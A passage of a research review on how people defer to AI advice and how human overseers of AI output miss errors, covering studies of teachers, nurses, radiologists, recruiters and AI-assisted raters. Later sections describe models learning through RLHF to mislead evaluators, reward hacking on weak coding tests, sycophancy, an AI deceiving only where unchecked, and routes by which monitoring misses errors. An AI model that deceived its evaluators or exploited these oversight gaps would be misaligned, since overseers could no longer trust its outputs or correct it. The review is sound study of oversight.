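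By that standard, many participants in these experiments behaved reasonably. The assistant looked like an ordinary chatbot, but the researchers had made it much less reliable than the chatbots participants knew. Shaw and Nave object that if people were responding to how accurate the AI seemed, feedback should have weakened their deference, yet much of that deference persisted. But with only seven puzzles, people saw very few errors. Suppose someone's past experience with chatbots is equivalent to seeing 20 answers, 18 of them right. After seeing this assistant get one puzzle right and two wrong, they could still expect it to be right about 83% of the time (19 out of 23).

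The case for deference is weaker when checking is easy. Fok argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. If an AI finds a route through a maze, a person can trace the route much faster than they could have found it. The bat-and-ball puzzle is also easy to check, because anyone can add up the two prices. A few seconds' work could keep someone from following wrong advice on such a puzzle. People rejected twice as much wrong advice when they received payment and feedback, which suggests that many could have checked the answers but hadn't thought it worthwhile.

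Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on the advisor's accuracy:

gain from checking = (1 − a) × k × L − a × r × M − cost of checking

Here a is the chance that the advisor is right, k is the share of its wrong answers that the check would catch, and r is the share of its right answers that the check would overturn. L is the harm from accepting a wrong answer, and M is the harm from rejecting a right one.

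Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time, and a person's checks catch 60% of its errors but overturn 5% of its right answers. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one each cost 20 cents, checking loses about a third of a cent per answer, even if it takes no effort. If accepting a wrong answer costs $10 instead, checking gains about 29 cents per answer, before counting the effort. So the same person could sensibly accept this advisor's answers in a quiz but check them in a pharmacy, where a wrong answer can do more harm.

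If someone can't tell right answers from wrong ones, k and r are equal, and checking only adds random rejections. The best policy is then to accept everything or reject everything, depending on a, L and M. It is therefore reasonable to follow an advisor one can't check if the advisor is accurate enough for the stakes.

An overseer who always defers, though, adds nothing to the AI's accuracy. Deferring also makes sense only if past performance is a guide to the next answer, which it may not be if the AI is trying to mislead. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were poor at recognising deception. Those whose assistant had argued for wrong answers throughout the first four conversations rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). An AI could build up an excellent record by being right whenever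 people could check and wrong only when they couldn't.

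## Professionals given faulty advice in their own work

Nurses, doctors, teachers and recruiters know far more about their work than the public knows about obscure films, so they should be better at noticing bad advice in their field. Reviews disagree on how experts respond. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most inclined to override algorithmic advice, even when they know it is more accurate.

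Both could be true if experts reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Expertise protects against faulty advice only if it helps experts tell which advice is wrong.

### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had 1,339 teachers in Greece each review one student exercise in their own subject. It had five answers, and a list showed which of them were right. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5 and told the others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then gave their own grade, which the researchers scored by its distance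 from the fair one:

remaining gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 was three points from the fair grade, and one who raised it to 7 was one point away. In the harsh version, this gap averaged 1.38 points when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap with the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both percentages measure the increase in the average gap, not in the number of teachers who missed the error.

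The student's work, the suggested grade and the error were identical, and only the label differed, so this design isolates the effect of teachers' beliefs about the source. Real AI grades and real teachers' grades might have contained different mistakes, and teachers might have been responding to those. Because the study didn't use real AI grades, the 22% doesn't measure how many of an AI grader's own mistakes teachers would catch.

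In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a direct test confirmed that the label's effect differed between the two versions. Goulas and colleagues think strictness made the AI seem competent, and calculate that its perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

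The label also explains only a small part of the remaining error. Anyone could work out the fair grade from the list, but when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, their final grades were still off by almost half of the original three points. In the lenient version, the average gap was about 1.9 points. No group graded the exercise without seeing the 5, so it is unclear how much that number influenced the teachers. Some may also have disagreed about what was fair. In their comments, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade.

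Years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect of the "AI" label, though this doesn't show whether experienced teachers corrected the grade better overall. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's summary of the research, *AI blind spot*, presents younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper's conclusion is more tentative because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap.

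### Patients whose risk the AI misjudged

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested people on a task where a mistake could cost a life. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the participants as 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

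- no AI help
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Better performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who were not.

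The percentages apparently compare the change in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI, so a fall can exceed 100%. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies 7 and other patients 4, a 100% fall would mean rating an emergency 4, the usual rating for a patient in no danger. A 120% fall would mean rating it 3.4.

These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, so they don't show whether it would help on average. If every prediction were either this good or this bad, participants would gain overall as long as no more than about a third were misleading. Morey and colleagues object to judging such a system by its average, because many small improvements can hide a rare disaster.

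The misleading predictions did so much harm partly because some concerned cases that participants handled easily by themselves. In theory, the nurses and the AI had complementary strengths, but participants followed the AI even where they would have done better without it. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

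Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. The researchers argue that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The analysis took clinical experience into account, but only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so it can't show much about how fully trained nurses would respond.

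### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

An earlier medical experiment more clearly compares professionals with different levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

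The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. The last column is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
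| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did better, by only about one point.

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. This means they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. This is the best evidence in these studies that expertise protects people from faulty advice, but it rests on five very experienced radiologists, and they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a wrong suggestion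 that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the figures measure how radiologists responded to advice presented as coming from an AI, not to a product in use. The experiment also did not have radiologists read the mammograms unaided, so some of the 12 may have been hard to classify with or without a suggestion.

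A later pilot study led by Yan Chen used a commercial AI tool and did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked a healthy breast as suspicious in another 14. The readers' median detection rate for the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

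The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. They may have been good at dismissing the AI's incorrect marks, or they may have applied a stricter criterion in the second round and called fewer cases of every kind suspicious. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so the order of the readings could also have contributed.

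### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Training in AI might help where clinical experience doesn't. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered evaluating their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

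Half of the doctors received the chatbot's six recommendations unaltered. The other half received them with errors that the researchers had put into three. The trial registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but serious errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. According to an earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for their final choice and for the next steps they proposed. A participant could therefore accept a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and still earn some of the points.

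Doctors scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% when some of the advice was flawed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the difference in the flawed cases was about 28 points for the full score and 37 for the final diagnosis.

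The trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every doctor had access to the chatbot. Doctors using only their usual sources might also have scored about 73%, in which case the flawed group would only have lost the benefit of good advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

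The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every doctor took it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The result shows only that the course was not enough to protect these doctors from errors they should have been able to recognise.

### When a better AI gets less help

More accurate advice may give people less reason to look for errors. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each decision had a known right answer.

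Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others had an AI that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua told those with an AI how accurate it was. The 85% and 75% systems were algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier study, so their mistakes arose naturally. After four practice cases without AI and eight with it, all with feedback, the recruiters made 32 decisions without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click to open each part of an application, which let Dell'Acqua measure how much they read.

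Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and followed the AI more automatically. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate, and explains this with a mathematical model. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and t measures its precision, with t = 1 meaning that the score is useless. If half of the applicants are good, then:

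chance that an applicant is good = s^(t−1) / [ s^(t−1) + (1 − s)^(t−1) ]

The recruiter can act on this estimate or study the application, which always reveals the truth but takes effort. Let C be that effort, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. Studying the application is worthwhile only if the estimate lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI gives more extreme estimates, so the recruiter studies fewer applications and may miss more errors in total.

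| | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications not studied, C = 0.1 | 20% | 51% |
| Wrong decisions, C = 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Wrong decisions, C = 0.3 | 9.0% | 7.1% |

In this example, the better AI leads to more mistakes when studying an application takes little effort, but to fewer when it takes a lot. The model also assumes that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity and argues that the same tension would exist without it, but the recruiters in the experiment were far from perfect.

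Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was larger on a second measure, which included recruiters' confidence, but even there it was only just statistically significant. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more positively, for example as performing "very well" instead of "well", so the wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the accuracy figure did.

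Collins's figures suggest that these recruiters should have relied more on the better AI. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85%, about 11 points higher than they did. To score 74.4%, they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. The lower effort may well be real, and it would be a serious problem in a job where careful checking exposes the AI's mistakes. But these applications seem to have contained too little evidence for extra reading to help much.

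More experienced recruiters were better at improving on the weaker AI's advice, and Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage mainly to them. But when the AI was perfect, the same independence made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters. Unlike the very experienced radiologists, they seem to have overturned good advice in the course of catching errors.

### What professional knowledge can protect against

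The studies measured the harm from wrong advice against different alternatives, so their percentages can't be ranked.

| Professionals | How often the advice was wrong | Evidence they could check | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Always (one grade each) | Every answer marked right or wrong | Same grade from a colleague |
| Nursing students and nurses | Varied by case | Vital signs and laboratory results | No AI |
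| Radiologists (2023) | 12 of 40 | The mammogram | Right suggestions |
| Doctors | 3 of 6, for half of them | Written case and reference sources | Unaltered chatbot advice |
| Recruiters | 0%, 15% or 25% | Job application | No AI, or an AI of different accuracy |

People did not always use the evidence they had. The teachers needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair grade, and the nursing participants had the patient's data in front of them, but a number from someone else still influenced both groups. The recruiters instead relied too much on their own reading of applications that contained little evidence of mathematical ability. Professional knowledge is most useful when the evidence is good and the person examines it before accepting the AI's answer.

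Accountability might encourage people to do that. In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests that radiologists would be less prone to automation bias if they felt responsible for their decisions. None of these experiments tested this by varying how accountable participants were. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever grade they gave, and the nursing students took part through a course. The recruiters had money at stake, but a wrong decision cost them little and harmed no real applicant. A doctor who has to answer for a patient's death might check more carefully, but might also find it easier to defend following a hospital's AI than overruling it.

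A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up examination, and in Yan Chen's pilot study the AI's misses were the errors that misled readers. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. They also warn against showing more marks to achieve this, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

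## Assistants for people who check AI output

Unlike doctors and nurses who use AI advice to judge a patient, someone who oversees AI has to judge the AI's own work, such as a factual claim, a planned action or a conversation with a user. A second AI can help by examining the work first, but it also makes mistakes and may be the same model that did the work. Whether this helps depends partly on how often the person and the second AI are wrong about the same things.

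### Shared and separate mistakes

Suppose a person and an AI each misjudge 35 out of 100 items. If they misjudge the same 35, neither can correct the other. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 12, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would get about 88 right.

In a study by Shi and colleagues, people and an AI model made partly overlapping errors. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people, voting without help, got 62.5% of the items right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. On 12.7% of the items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Some of that 12.7% is luck, because about half of the items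 had only two possible answers.

Checking output with a second AI would be cheaper than using a person, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different type of AI as the checker may not solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made correlated errors and that combining them brought only small gains.

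In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight sets of tasks, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. A checker's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it will correct. The overlap between a checker's errors and those of the model it checks is also hard to measure outside an experiment. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this usually requires the correct answers, which overseers lack where they most need them.

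### Candidate answers and subtasks

About half of the items Shi and colleagues used required a judgement about an AI's behaviour. People decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had acted suspiciously, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The other half were questions about facts, culture, reasoning and fairness, which are less like an overseer's job.

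The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model had scored below 70%, so that there would be errors to catch. The models made the errors themselves, but they probably erred much more often than a system that a company would trust with the same job. Three people judged each item without help, three with one form of help and three with the other.

In the first form of help, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The rater saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers hoped seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong.

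The second form of help used Gemini and divided the work:

1. Gemini stated the aim of the task, split it into subtasks and explained why each one mattered.
2. It answered each subtask several times. Its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed.
3. The rater saw the high-confidence answers already filled in and could edit them. The rater answered the remaining subtasks.
4. Gemini either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

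Each form of help used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the model.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The results are very different when the items the model got wrong are separated from those it got right. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the study's other results.

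| | Model wrong | Model right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

In each comparison, people corrected roughly 500 of the model's errors without help and over 200 fewer with it. The group with subtasks still scored slightly above the deference baseline, which is Gemini's accuracy alone (about 63.4%), mainly because people in that group overturned fewer right answers.

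The loss could matter in practice. People without help rejected the household robot's detailed but unsafe plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those with candidate answers and 84.9% for those with subtasks. People with help also approved safe plans more often, so they seem to have become more willing to approve plans in general.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They ran the three conditions as separate online studies and can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people supplied all 1,920 of the unassisted judgements about the robot, compared with 21 people who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, help would look harmful even if it had no effect. The reported margins of error account for chance differences between questions but not between people, so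 they don't cover this possibility.

The label "model wrong" also may not mean that the advice raters saw was wrong. The researchers scored each model on answers it had given separately, which sometimes differed from that advice. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when the researchers tested them but not when they helped people. Candidate answers lowered people's accuracy on one of these sets by 26 points, probably in part because raters used Sonnet's unresearched guesses instead of looking for the answer. The mismatch may also hide some of the harm, because a rater who followed good advice from a model that had been wrong in the test would have been counted as catching an error.

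Some of the errors that people and the AI appear to share may be correct answers scored against a wrong answer key. In one case, an AI agent's transcript contained the data theft that the model had described, and raters agreed that the agent was suspicious. Their answers were counted as wrong, apparently because the key recorded whether the agent's secret task had succeeded.

On the culture questions, people without help could type their answers in any format, and the software that processed the responses discarded 25.8% of theirs. It discarded almost none from people using the subtask screen. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions until the researchers corrected it.

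The fall in corrections is large, appears with both models and both forms of help, and remains when each set of tasks counts equally. It is therefore a serious warning, but only a randomised experiment that recorded the exact advice each person saw could establish its size.

### Why people missed the right answer

Candidate answers should have helped most when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and one of the alternatives was right. In those cases, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about users' preferences. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

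The reasons shown beside the candidate answers may explain this. In one conversation, a chatbot assumed the user was male when answering a question about their risk of an eating disorder, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct answer was that this was deceptive, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. Sonnet's argument for the wrong answer stated that the chatbot had been truthful, while its argument for the right answer began with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw these reasons chose the wrong answer. Hiding the model's confidence score does little good if the wording of its reasons reveals how confident it is.

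Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested earlier versions of both forms of help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their study included 1,886 questions and over 420 people, with GPT-5-mini as the only model. They gave help only on 191 questions where the model was least confident. They noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues randomised the order and people still overlooked the right answer, so the order of the suggestions can't be the whole explanation.

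The earlier study does not show the same fall in corrections. On the 122 test questions, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second change was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, and people did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But on average they did no worse on those questions than people without help. One possible reason is that the model had low confidence on all of them, and its arguments for wrong answers may have been less persuasive. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

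Subtasks failed in a different way. In Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on the culture questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. One question was about which of two replies a user preferred. Its subtasks were to judge whether one reply contained an irrelevant reference and which reply was better overall, and Gemini's answers all favoured the same reply. All three raters agreed with Gemini, although everyone without help had chosen the other reply. The subtasks looked like careful analysis, but every step came from the same model's opinion. The answer key may be unfair for this question, since the reference was to an earlier part of the conversation that nobody saw.

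Splitting up a task can also remove the question that the overseer is supposed to answer. Xu and colleagues tested people on a conversation about gardening in which an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With the subtasks, people got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. Shi and colleagues later had the model state the aim of the task first, and their raters did about as well on one set of deception questions with subtasks as without them (48.0% and 46.9%). That suggests the change helped, although the questions, models and people were also different.

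### Evidence without a verdict

If people adopt the AI's conclusion too readily, one remedy is to hide it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected exact quotes from the results, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people hired online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

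A person could be most useful on these sentences, so Jain and colleagues used them to compare nine forms of help with no help. People who saw only the search results and selected quotes scored 73.3%, against 67.3% for people without help. They scored higher than people without help when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about the same when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

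Quotes may work better because people have to reach their own conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues point out that quotes may also be sound when the AI's verdict is wrong. A person who reads a good source can correct the AI's misreading of it. In earlier reading-comprehension experiments by Parrish and colleagues, people also did best with quotes and no arguments.

There is still little evidence for this remedy. Of nine forms of help, only quotes produced a significant overall gain (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine comparisons could easily arise by chance. Jain and colleagues later tested raters who had practised the task. Without help, their accuracy had risen to 74.1% on the same sentences, and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing these raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A bonus for accuracy did not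 stop people from relying too much on the AI's verdict.

### Choosing between the person and the AI

A system can collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and choose between them, instead of helping the person. The usual rule is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and use the person's answer otherwise. This works if the AI's confidence is low on the items where people would do better.

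Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences, by using people's votes on the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest. They chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it, although a range of other thresholds also gave some improvement.

Adding quotes raised the combined score to 91.3%, but some of the people who saw them had already practised the task. In the later test, practised raters without help brought the combined score to 90.3%, so much of the apparent benefit of the quotes may have come from practice. The sentences also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and a better fact-checker would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

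Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on a wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. The model alone scored 68.9%, and the best combination of its answers with people's scored 69.3%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

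Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement and tried many more methods. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures, adjustments and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average score was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI working alone. An oracle would have gained more than ten points over either. Some combinations had modest success. For example, choosing the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unassisted people, scored 0.9 points above Sonnet over all the test items.

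Better calibration did not solve the problem, because the system needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The rate was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for the level of agreement among the human raters.

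Those figures are better than chance but too low to recover most of the available corrections, and the failures were concentrated in the tasks most relevant to safety. Three of the methods, one based on how consistently the model answered and two on the content of the question, missed the same useful human corrections, about 59% of them, on robot safety, deception and suspicious agents. On the other tasks, they jointly missed only 3% or 4%. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. This consistency looked like certainty, so the system kept Sonnet's answer even when all three people had given the right one.

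Assistance can make this problem worse. A system that combines human and AI answers already uses the AI's answer on most items, so it gains little when assistance makes people agree with correct AI answers. It still loses the corrections people would have made without assistance. When Shi and colleagues chose between human and AI answers by confidence, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the items the model got wrong. Subtasks lowered it by 1.7 points, which could be chance, but they also made people more confident, so the system chose human answers more often.

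A combined system therefore needs people whose judgements are independent of the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice, or showing evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did. They recommend testing both methods on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because a system that selects by confidence may never send those answers to a person.

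## Where the experiments stop resembling real oversight

Real oversight differs from these experiments in where the errors come from, how long the work lasts, how much anyone knows about the right answer, and who does the checking. Some of these differences make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work, and others make them look worse, so no single correction can convert a laboratory catch rate into a real one.

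### Errors shaped by training

Researchers usually test overseers with planted errors or with mistakes that a model happens to make. Training on human approval can produce a different kind of error, because it reinforces wrong answers that raters approve and makes the errors they notice rarer. The errors that survive tend to be the ones raters miss. If so, catch rates measured on planted errors overstate how often people would catch the errors of a system trained this way. The natural mistakes of ChatGPT and similar chatbots are probably a better guide, because developers have already trained these chatbots on people's ratings.

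Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by testing the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's output, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on people's assessments of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In the other task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded this model for passing each problem's two easiest automatic tests. They had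 noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers for the stories and ten engineering and computer science students for the programs. The freelancers had the story in front of them and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

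| | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on assessments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

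The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 27% of the official tests, but not the untrained model's, which passed 58%.

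These results are from 2024 and involve models far weaker than today's. The three-minute limit is also far too short for reading a whole QuALITY story. Readers without a time limit produced the answer key, so the trained model would presumably have fooled far fewer people who had read the whole text. In the programming experiment, the researchers deliberately built the evaluators' habit of using simple tests into the reward. The result shows what a model learns from a reward with that flaw, but not how common such rewards are.

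Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. How much a model learns to mislead people therefore depends on what the reward measures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because computers can check the solutions. Training with a thorough automatic check does little to reward misleading people. The incentive is stronger on tasks where human approval is the only reward available, which are also the tasks where developers most need a human overseer.

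Later work has focused on why this happens. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) interprets the story result as the model's sudden switch to a persuasive style that the flawed reward favours. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences make a trained model more likely to agree with its users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a released product. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o told a user who felt like both a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful." Almost anyone else reading the reply could see the problem, though the user might not. The errors in the story experiment were harder to spot, because even a neutral evaluator missed them.

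Methods that work on planted deception may fail on errors like these. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a similar detector scored 99.3% at recognising that code, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

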